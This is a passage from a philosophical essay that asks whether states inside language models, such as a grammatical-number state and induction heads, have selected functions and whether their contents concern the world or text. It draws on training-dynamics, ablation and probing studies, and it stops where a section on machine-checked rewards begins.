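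The natural solution is to use derived functions again. The weights that produce the number state have the relational function of producing a state that matches the number of the sentence's subject. A particular sentence makes this function more specific. Given "The wugs near the cabinet", the weights are supposed to produce the plural state, even if no earlier sentence contained "wugs". The resulting activations inherit the function of passing the subject's number to the verb.

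This solution also explains why it doesn't matter that a model's weights usually stay fixed during use. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement can still be agents after engineers "freeze" them, because their outputs still result from the right kind of learning. The same reasoning applies to functions, since a heart doesn't need to be evolving to have the function of pumping.

It is less clear that every weight has a function of its own. Butlin speaks of combinations of weights, and the formulas show why. The change in w depends on h, and the change in the weights that produce h depends on w. If w were negative, a state that marked plurals with negative numbers would work just as well. Training stabilises the producer and the reader as a pair, and each has its function as part of that pair.

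### Do the engineers' intentions matter?

A corkscrew's spiral is for gripping the cork because someone designed it to do that. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions of this sort, because engineers don't know what the components do and so lack the beliefs needed to give each one a purpose.

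Butlin's account doesn't conflict with this argument. On his view, the number state gets its function from its effects during training, whatever the engineers believed. Hurshman's conclusion rules out only a different source of functions.

*Doing without etiological functions* rejects even that conclusion. Its example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have known this, but the essay holds that forming those structures was still a function of the minerals, because that is how they contributed to the concrete's intended purpose. It says that a system has a *deployment function* when people design, deploy or use it for a purpose, and that its parts have deployment functions when they contribute to that purpose. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions,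 a number state that helps it answer them has a deployment function, even if the chatbot was trained only on next-token prediction.

The essay favors deployment functions because researchers usually want to explain how a model does what people now use it for. That is reasonable, but it replaces the question of what training produced the state for. The states of the accidental copy of Pythia-1b, which nobody trained, would acquire deployment functions as soon as someone used the copy. A deployment function is closer to a causal-role function with a purpose added, because the purpose determines which capacity is relevant and the part's function is its present contribution to that capacity.

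The Roman concrete example does help defend derived functions, though. Engineers intend gradient descent to produce weights that predict text. If that intention can give functions to parts of the resulting network without the engineers knowing what those parts are, then the number state could have a function both because of the engineers' purpose and because of its own effects during training.

### Could selection act on whole models?

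Harding notes that language models also undergo selection, since "less successful models quickly fade into obsolescence." Developers train several versions of a model, release one, and base later models on what worked. Users then abandon some models for others. Because these models are real rivals and the winners are copied, the process might count as selection even on a strict theory.

Selection among competing models is a poor source of functions for a particular internal state. People choose models for their price, speed and skill at writing code. If all the serious competitors get subject-verb agreement right, agreement can't explain why one model succeeded over another, so there is no selection for it. The state that tracks grammatical number would survive in the winning model because the model was chosen for other traits, just as the green balls in Sober's toy reached the bottom because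 they were small.

Competition between models could give the number state a proper function if some models lost because they got their verbs wrong. This may have happened with early language models. But that competition would involve only a few decisions by developers and users, whereas an ordinary training run contains an enormous number of sentences that directly affect the state. If the state has a proper function, it is much more likely to come from training than from competition.

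### Copies, compressed models and students

Exact copies of a trained model can keep its functions because they descend from it. Compression is usually a kind of imperfect copying. For example, developers often store each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it slightly. The rounded weight still descends from the original, so its function should survive, even if the rounding is so rough that the internal state no longer works.

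Pruning saves space by setting some weights to zero and keeping the rest, which is differential retention. If developers keep the weights whose removal would most damage the predictions, those weights remain because of what they do, and Garson's theory might give them functions even if gradient descent had not. But a simpler method keeps the largest weights. This is selection for size, though it may also be selection of useful weights, because useful weights tend to be large.

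In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, to match the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives each token. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights and may organise its activations differently, so its states must get their functions from its own training. In that training, the teacher's probability replaces y in the formula. Suppose the teacher mistakenly gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after "The key to the cabinets". For a student that starts at w = 0, the rate is (0.5 − 0.6) × (−1) = +0.1, so this sentence weakens the connection from the subject's number to the verb. A human text with "is" would have strengthened it. The student's states therefore have the function of helping to match the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong.

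Butlin reaches a similar conclusion about a system trained by supervised learning to imitate an agent. He denies that the imitator is an agent, even if it behaves identically, because the actions' value in getting later rewards explains its behaviour only by explaining where its training data came from. Similarly, the teacher's history explains why the student's training data look as they do, but it doesn't give the student's states the teacher's functions.

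### Further training

Developers often train a model further for a new task, which may use an old state in a new way. Suppose they train a model to say whether a text mentions more than one object, and a new connection with weight u carries h to the answer "yes". If they keep the old weights fixed and train only u, the new connection may acquire a function, but the old state's survival doesn't depend on the new task. Likewise, a probe reads the state successfully but doesn't give it the function of informing researchers, at least on a historical theory.

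If the developers train all the weights, training on the new task can change the state. In a text about one pair of scissors, the subject is plural but the right answer is "no". With u = 0.5 and h = +1, the rate for h is 0.62 × 0.5, or about +0.31, so training lowers h. That makes the model more likely to answer "no", but also more likely to write "the scissors is". The answer and the verb now both depend on the state, and the best value for one differs from the best value for the other.

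Theories of function disagree about whether the state keeps its original function after this change. On Millikan's theory, a state doesn't lose its original function just because it acquires another. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith count only recent selection, so for them the old function lasts only as long as training continues to maintain the state for its effect on verbs. A new training set of ordinary sentences would probably do that, but one containing only lists of objects and yes-or-no answers might not. Neither view specifies how many training steps it takes for a function to lapse, and Harding notes that training in several stages with different objectives already makes it harder to say which process stabilised a model's abilities.

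The part that performs a function can also change while the model's ability stays much the same. *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) tracked how much various components supported a network's capabilities during training. Across 72 sections of its experiments, it recorded 228 "hand-offs", in which a different component became the main support. Suppose that, late in training, a second state replaces the number state in helping the model to choose verbs. The number state still has the longer history of helping, so choosing verbs may be its function under a theory that counts the whole of training. Under a theory that counts only the most recent training, that function would belong to the second state, which is also the one a researcher would find by intervening on the finished model.

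## What evidence shows what an internal state was selected for?

Experiments on a finished model can't show what its states were selected for, since the accidental copy of Pythia-1b would give the same results. A claim about a proper function needs evidence about the past. For the state at "keys", a researcher would have to show that:

1. during training, the state or an earlier version of it supplied the subject's number to the verb,
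2. doing so lowered the loss on the training text, and
3. training would not have built or kept the state if it had not done so.

A state can have an effect during training that doesn't lower the loss. For example, it might pass on the plurality of "cabinets" and raise the probability of "are" when the next word is actually "is". The counterfactual in the list is needed to distinguish selection for an effect from selection of whatever accompanies it. But it is a test, not part of the definition of a function. A state that helps to predict both verbs and pronouns might survive the loss of either benefit alone, and both could still be among its functions. Attributing Millikan's derived functions to a state requires the same evidence, because the state inherits only the functions that training performs by producing it.

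### Watching a state appear

Developers can save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study that uses them. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads, which bring information from earlier positions to later ones. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

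Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. To see how much a model gains from having more preceding text, they measured how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, induction heads formed and the overall loss fell unusually steeply.

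The changes in loss on individual tokens were what copying would produce. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the loss fell on the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. It rose on the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

The timing alone is weak evidence. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have acquired something more general in this period, such as a way to combine the work of different layers, and that this produced both the induction heads and the improvement. They also had only 15 checkpoints for their large models. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do what an induction head does. One-layer models, which normally don't show this improvement, then showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier.

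Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from small attention-only models at different points in training. From the start of the steep fall to the end of training, induction heads produced almost all of the gain from earlier text. This is direct evidence that the heads had their effect while training was still shaping them. The researchers had no such results for their full-scale models.

Researchers can now follow subject–verb agreement in a similar way, because the Pythia models come with 144 intermediate checkpoints (*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, 2024). In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tested Pythia-1b on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The last checkpoint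 they studied had been trained on 286 billion tokens, so the model acquired most of this ability in the first 1.4% of that training.

To identify the states responsible, they used a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with a single set of features. They then estimated how much each feature favoured the right verb over the wrong one at each checkpoint. One feature responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 2% came at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. For a feature that responds to the singular noun "woman", the shares were 55%, 10% and 34%. In general, features for grammatical classes became more important relative to those for particular words and word fragments, which became less important.

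These features kept changing after accuracy levelled off, so stable accuracy doesn't show that training maintained the same state throughout. Anyone making a historical claim about "the" number state of Pythia-1b would have to specify which feature and which part of training they mean.

Bayazit and colleagues come close to showing that particular features affected verbs during training. But they estimated most of these effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn, and they used test sentences instead of the training text. They also warn that their conclusions may depend on which checkpoints they chose. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reduces that risk by using 32 checkpoints for each Pythia model and choosing them before fitting any features. More checkpoints make the timing more precise, but they can't show what would have happened if a feature had been useless.

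### Suppressing a structure during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, and intervened on the training process. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically connected words, such as the adjective and noun in "ugly nests". This structure appears suddenly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the model's scores on grammatical tests improve soon afterwards.

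To see whether the structure mattered, they added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss, D(x_i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on x_i, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention between connected words, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

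| Syntactic attention | Ordinary loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training made the model worse at both its training task and grammar, which is good evidence that this attention structure normally lowers the loss. But promoting it raised the loss even more than suppressing it did, so more of it isn't always better. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training helped slightly, although this advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another strategy, which the model learns sooner when syntactic attention is unavailable.

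This experiment removes a structure and measures how much worse the model does. It doesn't test whether the structure would still appear if it had no benefit. The result also doesn't show which effect of the structure was beneficial. "Ugly" is a useful clue to "nests" because of what the words mean as well as how they are connected. The heads might therefore have been selected for finding informative words, which are often grammatical neighbours, rather than for tracking grammar itself.

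### Holding parts of a circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the parts of an induction circuit depend on each other. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labeled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a while it split its guesses between the two labels, with about 50% accuracy. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

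Clamping holds some activations at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the model learns. The abrupt improvement normally took about 200,000 iterations to appear. Supplying the first layer's part of the circuit ready-made reduced this to about 75,000. When everything needed to find the matching image was supplied, the model learned to copy the label smoothly.

This fits the formula for dL/dh, according to which training shapes a state only through the later computations that use it. A part that finds the matching image lowers the loss very little until another part can copy the label. The results also link particular parts to particular demands of the task. Using more image classes slowed learning to match but not learning to copy, while using more labels slowed learning to copy but not learning to match.

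Singh and colleagues also found that removing any one second-layer head from the trained model had almost no effect, except for the strongest head, whose removal lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. But most of the heads could do much of the task by themselves, and having several made training faster. Testing them one at a time after training would misleadingly suggest that most of them did nothing, although training had strengthened them as induction heads.

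Any single second-layer head could also learn the task if the others were switched off from the start of training, so a head can have been selected for matching and copying even if the model could have learned the task without it. The test is whether the head would have become an induction head if matching and copying had not lowered the loss.

For very simple models, researchers can answer some questions about training history mathematically. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, prove that training a modified transformer on a minimal task changes its weights in at most 19 independent directions. In their experiments, three of these directions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. We should not expect an equally short description of how Pythia-1b acquired its grammar.

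### Removing the benefit

The most direct way to test whether a state depends on its benefit is to remove the benefit and train again. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this for induction heads, using models with a billion weights. They kept the training text the same but ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could predict by copying. This removed the loss on 31.7% of the tokens. As a control, they trained another model for 5,000 steps while ignoring an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. At that point, the results were:

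| Training | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Copyable tokens ignored | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The model trained without the copyable tokens also developed fewer and weaker induction heads. The control shows that this wasn't simply because it had less to learn from.

The experiment also helps identify which benefit the heads were selected for. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most of what models learn from their context. This could include tasks where the answer isn't there to copy, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". On 34 such tasks, the model trained without copyable tokens averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the examples never included the right answer, the model trained without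 copyable tokens did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Its training still rewarded whatever helps with such tasks, but induction heads mostly failed to form. This suggests that ordinary training selects the heads for copying, even if they sometimes help with other tasks.

However, Şahin and colleagues ignored the loss only where copying would have given the right token, so wrong copies were still penalised. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, a second "Mrs Dursley" would no longer count towards the loss, but the first "Mrs Potter" would. Because copying could then only increase the loss, training would act against an induction head that might otherwise have survived as a harmless by-product. The model did get worse at repeating natural text as training went on. A cleaner experiment would ignore the loss wherever copying makes a prediction, whether right or wrong.

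The experiment tests whether induction heads form, but not whether training keeps them. To test whether training keeps them, a researcher could start with a model whose heads already work, remove the benefit they provide, and keep training. Without weight decay, the heads might remain for a long time because nothing disturbs them. The experiment's main results also come from a single random seed.

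In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributed to the growth of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. The most influential samples were very repetitive, and included computer markup and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues then retrained the models after removing or duplicating the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total. Removing them delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Changing the same number of random samples had little effect.

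But the heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and they grew noticeably even when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored a random 95% of the samples. Repetition is so common that removing the most influential samples changes when the heads form but not whether they do. Verb agreement is probably at least as widespread, so deleting documents would be a poor way to test the number state.

A better test would be to train a model on the same text but ignore the loss on every verb whose form depends on the subject's number. A control run would ignore the loss on random tokens instead. If the number state still formed, the next step would be to also ignore the loss on words such as "it" and "they", since predicting them could be enough to maintain the state.

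Changing the text could also help separate the subject's number from the nearest noun's. In the earlier example, the nearest noun matched the verb in 90% of sentences, which gave its connection an average rate of −0.4. In a corpus where the two matched only half the time, the average would be 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. Training would then not initially change that connection on average, while the subject's connection would still have a rate of −0.5. If the usual state still formed, the subject's number would be enough to explain it. This wouldn't prove that the subject's number was responsible in the original run, where both cues were available.

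### By-products and untrained networks

Some features of organisms look important but are side effects of something else. Biologists call these spandrels, and the human chin may be one. Chen and colleagues point out that a structure in a language model could also be a spandrel. Or it could be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but no longer is. Removing a vestigial structure might still do damage because other parts of the model have become entangled with it, so an intervention on the finished model could make it look essential.

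A model can contain interpretable features even before training. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained Pythia models, to the same models before training, and to versions with randomised weights. They then had a language model explain each sampled feature, and tested how well the explanation picked out the tokens that activated the feature.

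In many cases, explanations of autoencoder features scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores were more similar for large models than for small ones such as Pythia-70m. Scores were close to chance only when each token's vector was replaced with new random noise every time the token appeared. A random network can evidently preserve enough of the differences between tokens for an autoencoder to find features that are easy to describe.

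Features in the random networks, though, tended to respond to one token or a few and were no more complex in later layers, whereas later-layer features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score alone doesn't show that training produced a feature, and they recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks.

If an untrained network has a feature that responds to "keys", the feature has no proper function on the historical theories, because no process has selected it for anything. It may still have a causal-role function, for instance if it helps explain how the network gives different outputs for "keys" and "key". Training an autoencoder to find the feature doesn't give it a proper function, since that training selects a way of describing the network's activations, not the activations themselves.

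If training then starts to use the feature to predict verbs, the feature can acquire a proper function. So finding it at the first checkpoint rules out training as its original cause, but not as the reason it is still there. (One of the randomised versions kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, so its features may owe something to training after all. The models from before training are the clearer case.)

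### What control tasks rule out

A probe's high score can mislead in a similar way, so researchers use control tasks with randomised labels. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that each word keeps the same random label throughout the dataset, so "keys" might always be labelled "singular" and "cabinet" always "plural". The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe gets 97% of the real labels right and 60% of the random ones, its selectivity is 37 percentage points.

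Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as multi-layer ones but were more selective, meaning that their accuracy fell further when the labels were assigned at random. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 percentage points less than on the real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe, but other tests in the same work suggested it was the most selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a model's states can't contain the information needed for a random task. If a state identifies the word, for example, a probe can use it to look up whatever label the word received.

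Researchers now design controls for more specific alternative explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states would help a model recover an answer when transferred to another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To test for this, a control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

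High selectivity may show that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) holds, but it doesn't show why the model encodes that property. Running the same probe on the untrained model would show whether the information was available before training. In the Othello study, probes did much worse on an untrained network. If the probe does better on the trained model, training probably caused the improvement, but the improvement may have been a side effect of learning something else.

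### How far the evidence reaches

Induction heads are the best case for a proper function. Olsson and colleagues showed that the heads had their effect throughout the relevant part of training in small models, and that the loss decreased on the tokens that copying predicts. Şahin and colleagues showed that, in a larger model, the heads mostly fail to form when copying brings no benefit. These results make it very likely that ordinary training selects induction heads for copying. But none of the studies discussed here establishes all three conditions for one state in one model, and the strongest test of the counterfactual also penalised copying.

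There is much less evidence of what a number state was selected for. Bayazit and colleagues traced when features started to affect verbs in Pythia-1b, and they found effects in a direction that would normally lower the loss on grammatical text. But they didn't test whether the features would have appeared without that benefit.

These studies also concern fairly small models, mostly in pre-training. Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM have public training checkpoints, but most developers, including those of the leading commercial chatbots, don't release any. Outside researchers can't check when a state appeared in those models, and they usually lack the training data needed to retrain the models with a benefit removed.

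Researchers who can't inspect a closed model's training can still argue by comparison. If the same kind of attention head appears for the same reason in every model whose training they can inspect, it probably appeared for that reason in a closed model with a similar design. The argument is weaker for states that depend on post-training, because developers use different examples and rewards and often keep them private.

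## Are the contents about the world or about text?

Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model predicts "Paris", and given "The Colosseum is in", it predicts "Rome". Suppose a researcher finds a state at the landmark's name that falls into one range for landmarks in Paris and another for landmarks in Rome, and that changing the state changes which city the model names. The state correlates with the landmark's location, which is the obvious candidate for what it represents, but also with which city's name tends to appear near the landmark's name, and a model trained only on text has encountered nothing else. The number state at "keys" didn't raise this problem, because grammatical number is itself a property of text.

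The descriptions disagree about Disneyland Paris, which is in the town of Chessy, some 30 kilometres east of the city. If the state at the park's name falls into the Paris range, whether it is correct depends on what it represents:

| If the state represents | its content here is | which is |
|---|---|---|
| where the landmark is | the park is in Paris | false |
| where people think it is | people think the park is in Paris | true if enough of them do |
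| which names go together | "Paris" usually accompanies the park's name | true |

### The frog's problem

The frog's signal raised the same difficulty. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was a fly, and nearly every fly was food. Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection therefore can't determine which of the three the signal represents, since the same frogs would have survived whichever of the three it represented.

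Snapping at flies would not have helped the frog if flies had not been nutritious. If food had been pale, snapping at it would have helped, but the frog's eye would have missed it. So both properties belong in the history, since being food made the response worthwhile and being small and dark triggered the signal. On Millikan's theory the signal represents food, and on Neander's it represents something small and dark. We can't choose between the theories from the history alone.

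The candidate contents of the landmark state form a causal chain. The tower is in Paris, so people believe it is, so they write "Paris" after its name, so a model that predicts "Paris" has a low loss. The state carries information about every step in this chain.

The consumer's behaviour might determine whether a representation is about the world or about text. *Teleosemantics* takes this approach, using the example of monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. In a language model, the later layers respond to the Paris state by raising the probability of "Paris". During pre-training, that response lowers the loss when the next token is "Paris", regardless of where the landmark is.

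For example, suppose 70% of the training sentences that begin "Disneyland Paris is in" continue with "Paris" and 30% with "Chessy". A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.61 on that token. A model that gives "Chessy" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.64, so pre-training would push it back towards the common mistake.

Neander's theory also seems to imply that the contents are about text, since the earlier layers respond to names and the words around them. Her argument that the frog's signal represents the object and not the light applies here only if training favoured responding to the landmark's location, but in the Disneyland case it favoured the opposite.

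### Information and structure

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions, meaning that they represent the world truly or falsely depending on how it is. They draw on several leading theories of representation. For information-based theories, they rely on probes that extract facts about the world from activations. They also argue that research on "world models" inside language models shows a capacity for effective reasoning about the world, and they consider structural theories, which require a representation to mirror the structure of what it represents.

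Probes can't settle whether the contents are about the world or about text, because a probe that decodes a landmark's city also decodes the city name that usually accompanies it. The structure of a model's states looks more promising as evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggest that Llama-2 arranges its states for cities as the cities are arranged on the globe, which seems closer to geography than to a list of words. But people also write similar things about neighbouring places, so the same arrangement may mirror patterns in text.

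Structural correspondences are also easy to find. Any three activation patterns can be ordered by the value of a unit that differs in each, and that order can be matched to Paris, Lyon and Marseille from north to south, even if the unit has nothing to do with geography.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* holds that a structural correspondence can ground real-world content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains why the system succeeds at a task. Suppose a model decides which of two cities is farther north by comparing their positions along one direction in its activations. Moving Lyon's position past that of Paris along this direction should then make the model answer "Lyon". If it does, the arrangement helps determine the model's answer.

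Whether a model's contents are about the world also depends on its task. The main problem the paper raises is that a system confined to text may never perform a task where success depends on the world. It concludes that content about the world is still a real possibility, to be tested empirically. To find out whether a model has such content, we need to know what counted as success in its training.

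### Human feedback and the Vector Grounding Problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) that training can give a language model a standard of success that depends on the world. The title adapts Steve Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", the problem of how the symbols in a classical computer program could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. The vector version is whether the vectors a language model computes with are ever about things like dogs or rainstorms. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that having such content wouldn't imply that the model has a mind or understands language.

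Their argument has four steps:

1. A state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection favoured it for carrying that information.
2. The information may travel through a long and indirect chain. People perceive and act in the world and then write about it, so text carries information about the world, and so can states that a model learns from text.
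3. Developers fine-tune chatbots to give accurate answers, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
4. States that help the model give true answers persist through this training because of the information they carry about the world. They therefore meet both conditions in the first step.

The second step, that information about the world can reach a model through human writers, is fairly secure. Most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and other people, yet our thoughts are about quarks and cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models, unlike any animal, depend completely on such intermediaries. But someone who denies that information can pass through human writers to a model would have to explain why it can pass through them to human readers.

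*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* points out that the harder question is whether the resulting functions really involve the world. The doubt arises because a language model only ever assigns probabilities to tokens. It helps to distinguish a part's proximate function, which is its immediate job, from its ultimate function, which is what that job is for. The proximate function of a frog's prey-catching system is to move the tongue, and its ultimate function is to feed the frog. After fine-tuning, a chatbot's proximate function may still be to predict tokens, while its ultimate function is to answer questions correctly. If so, the landmark really had to be in Paris for the landmark state's consumer to succeed.

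Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire worldly functions from its prompt. Given "Louvre: Paris. Colosseum: Rome. Prado:", a model continues with "Madrid". The examples make the landmark's city relevant, rather than its age or architect. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), describes this part of their argument as an appeal to mesa-optimisation, a process that works like learning but happens while the model runs and doesn't change its weights.

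Probably nothing in the prompt amounts to selection, since the user supplied the correct answers and the model doesn't selectively keep the states that produced them. A derived function is more plausible. If training gave the model the general function of continuing whatever pattern its prompt contains, then a prompt about cities makes that function more specific. But a prompt that wrongly pairs the Colosseum with Paris and the Louvre with Rome does the same, and the model's states then have the function of continuing the mistake. A prompt can therefore at most pass on whatever connection to the world its examples already have.

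### Is predicting text ever enough?

The first preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in April 2023, and its readers thought its argument depended mainly on feedback and prompts. Coelho Mollo and Millière still call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one, but they now also argue, "more tentatively", that training on text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. They find this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

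Games are the best case because no move in a corpus of legal Othello games conflicts with the position on the board, so a model can't predict the text better by ignoring the board. But ordinary writers make mistakes, tell lies and write novels, and wherever they do, a model that followed the facts would have a higher loss than one that followed what the writers wrote.

A model might still need the facts to predict the mistakes. Suppose guidebooks in the corpus nearly always place Disneyland Paris in Chessy, while holidaymakers' posts place it in Paris. The model could handle both by keeping one state for the park's location and another for the kind of writer, then combining them to choose a word. A researcher could test this by putting the same unfinished sentence in a guidebook and in a holidaymaker's post. If the location state stayed the same while the predicted word changed, that state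 would not represent the next word or the writer's belief, though it might still represent what careful writers say.

The argument from selection also implies that seeing and moving are neither necessary nor sufficient for worldly content. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model trained on images may represent only patterns of pixels, and that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't by itself change what the model's states refer to. They contrast this with recent robot models whose training combines images, language and actions. Training preserves some of these models' states because they help choose actions that have the intended result, which makes this case much closer to the frog's.

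### Facts or beliefs about facts?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the claim that training selects states for their relation to the world. It concludes that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, or facts about which words appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of the model's outputs.

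Consider how the ratings work. Suppose a model answers "Chessy" with probability p and "Paris" otherwise. Let z be its score for "Chessy" relative to "Paris", so that p = σ(z), and let R_C and R_P be the shares of raters who approve of each answer. The average approval, R, changes with z at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dz} = p(1-p)(R_C - R_P)$$

If 40% of raters approve only of "Chessy" and 60% only of "Paris", then at p = 0.5 the rate is 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.05, so training to increase approval makes the false answer more likely. If all the raters consult a map and approve only of "Chessy", the rate is 0.25 × (1 − 0) = +0.25, and training makes the true answer more likely. The formula has no term for where the park is, just as the pre-training loss has no term for whether a sentence is true.

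This supports the claim about beliefs but doesn't prove it. A rater's belief comes between the fact and the reward, much as light comes between the fly and the frog's eye, and an intermediate link isn't automatically the content. When raters check a map, fine-tuning rewards true answers that conflict with what most people write, and the best explanation of the model's improvement includes where the park is. But if they share a popular mistake, the explanation includes their belief and not the fact. So human feedback can select states for tracking facts, but only on topics where raters make some effort to find out what is true.

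*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, such as understanding, without representing it. If so, a model could be competent about Paris even if all its states were about words and beliefs, and whether its contents are about the world or about text matters less than it may seem.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues instead that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production that their makers construct. But he is asking what the whole model represents, in the sense that a scientific model represents its target. A language model could represent appropriate writing in that sense while one of its internal states represented a landmark's location, just as a globe may represent a mapmaker's ideal while a dot on it represents Lyon.

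### Second-hand contact

Cojocariu accepts that training is a real process of selection and that a real causal chain runs from the world to a model's weights. He objects that teleosemantics got its plausibility from animals such as frogs, in which three things coincide. The frog's states are selected in the world they represent, the standard of success comes from the frog's own bodily needs, and the states are useful for staying alive. These things do not coincide in a language model, which learns from text, takes its standard of success from human raters, and has states that are useful for producing suitable language.

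He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. If someone removes the fly, the frog's signal stops. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's state for "fire", but putting out a fire doesn't change that state.

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum and dust storms have replaced rain. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. He compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

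The comparison proves less than he wants. A map of Earth is about Earth wherever it is taken, and a map drawn from other maps can still put a river in the wrong place. Lack of coupling doesn't rule out content in people either. If a crew dismantled the Eiffel Tower overnight, a traveller cut off from the news would go on believing that it was in Paris. Her belief would be false, but it would still be about the tower rather than about guidebooks.

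But the traveller has seen other towers and cities, and Cojocariu thinks this kind of contact must come first. On his view, a child connects with cats before learning the word "cat", and language then coordinates with that connection. He holds that only creatures that experience the world can achieve grounding, and that no history of training on text could supply it. This is a reason to reject teleosemantics as a complete theory of content. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the theory requires selection for carrying information, and that direct contact is only the most familiar way for such selection to occur.

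His point about borrowed standards is stronger, because it applies even if the theory is right. If the model is connected to the truth only through its raters, its states can be no more about the world than the raters' judgements are.

### When a machine checks the answer

Some post-training rewards do not depend on anyone's opinion of the output. For example, a model writes a program, a computer runs it on tests, and the model receives a reward if the program passes.

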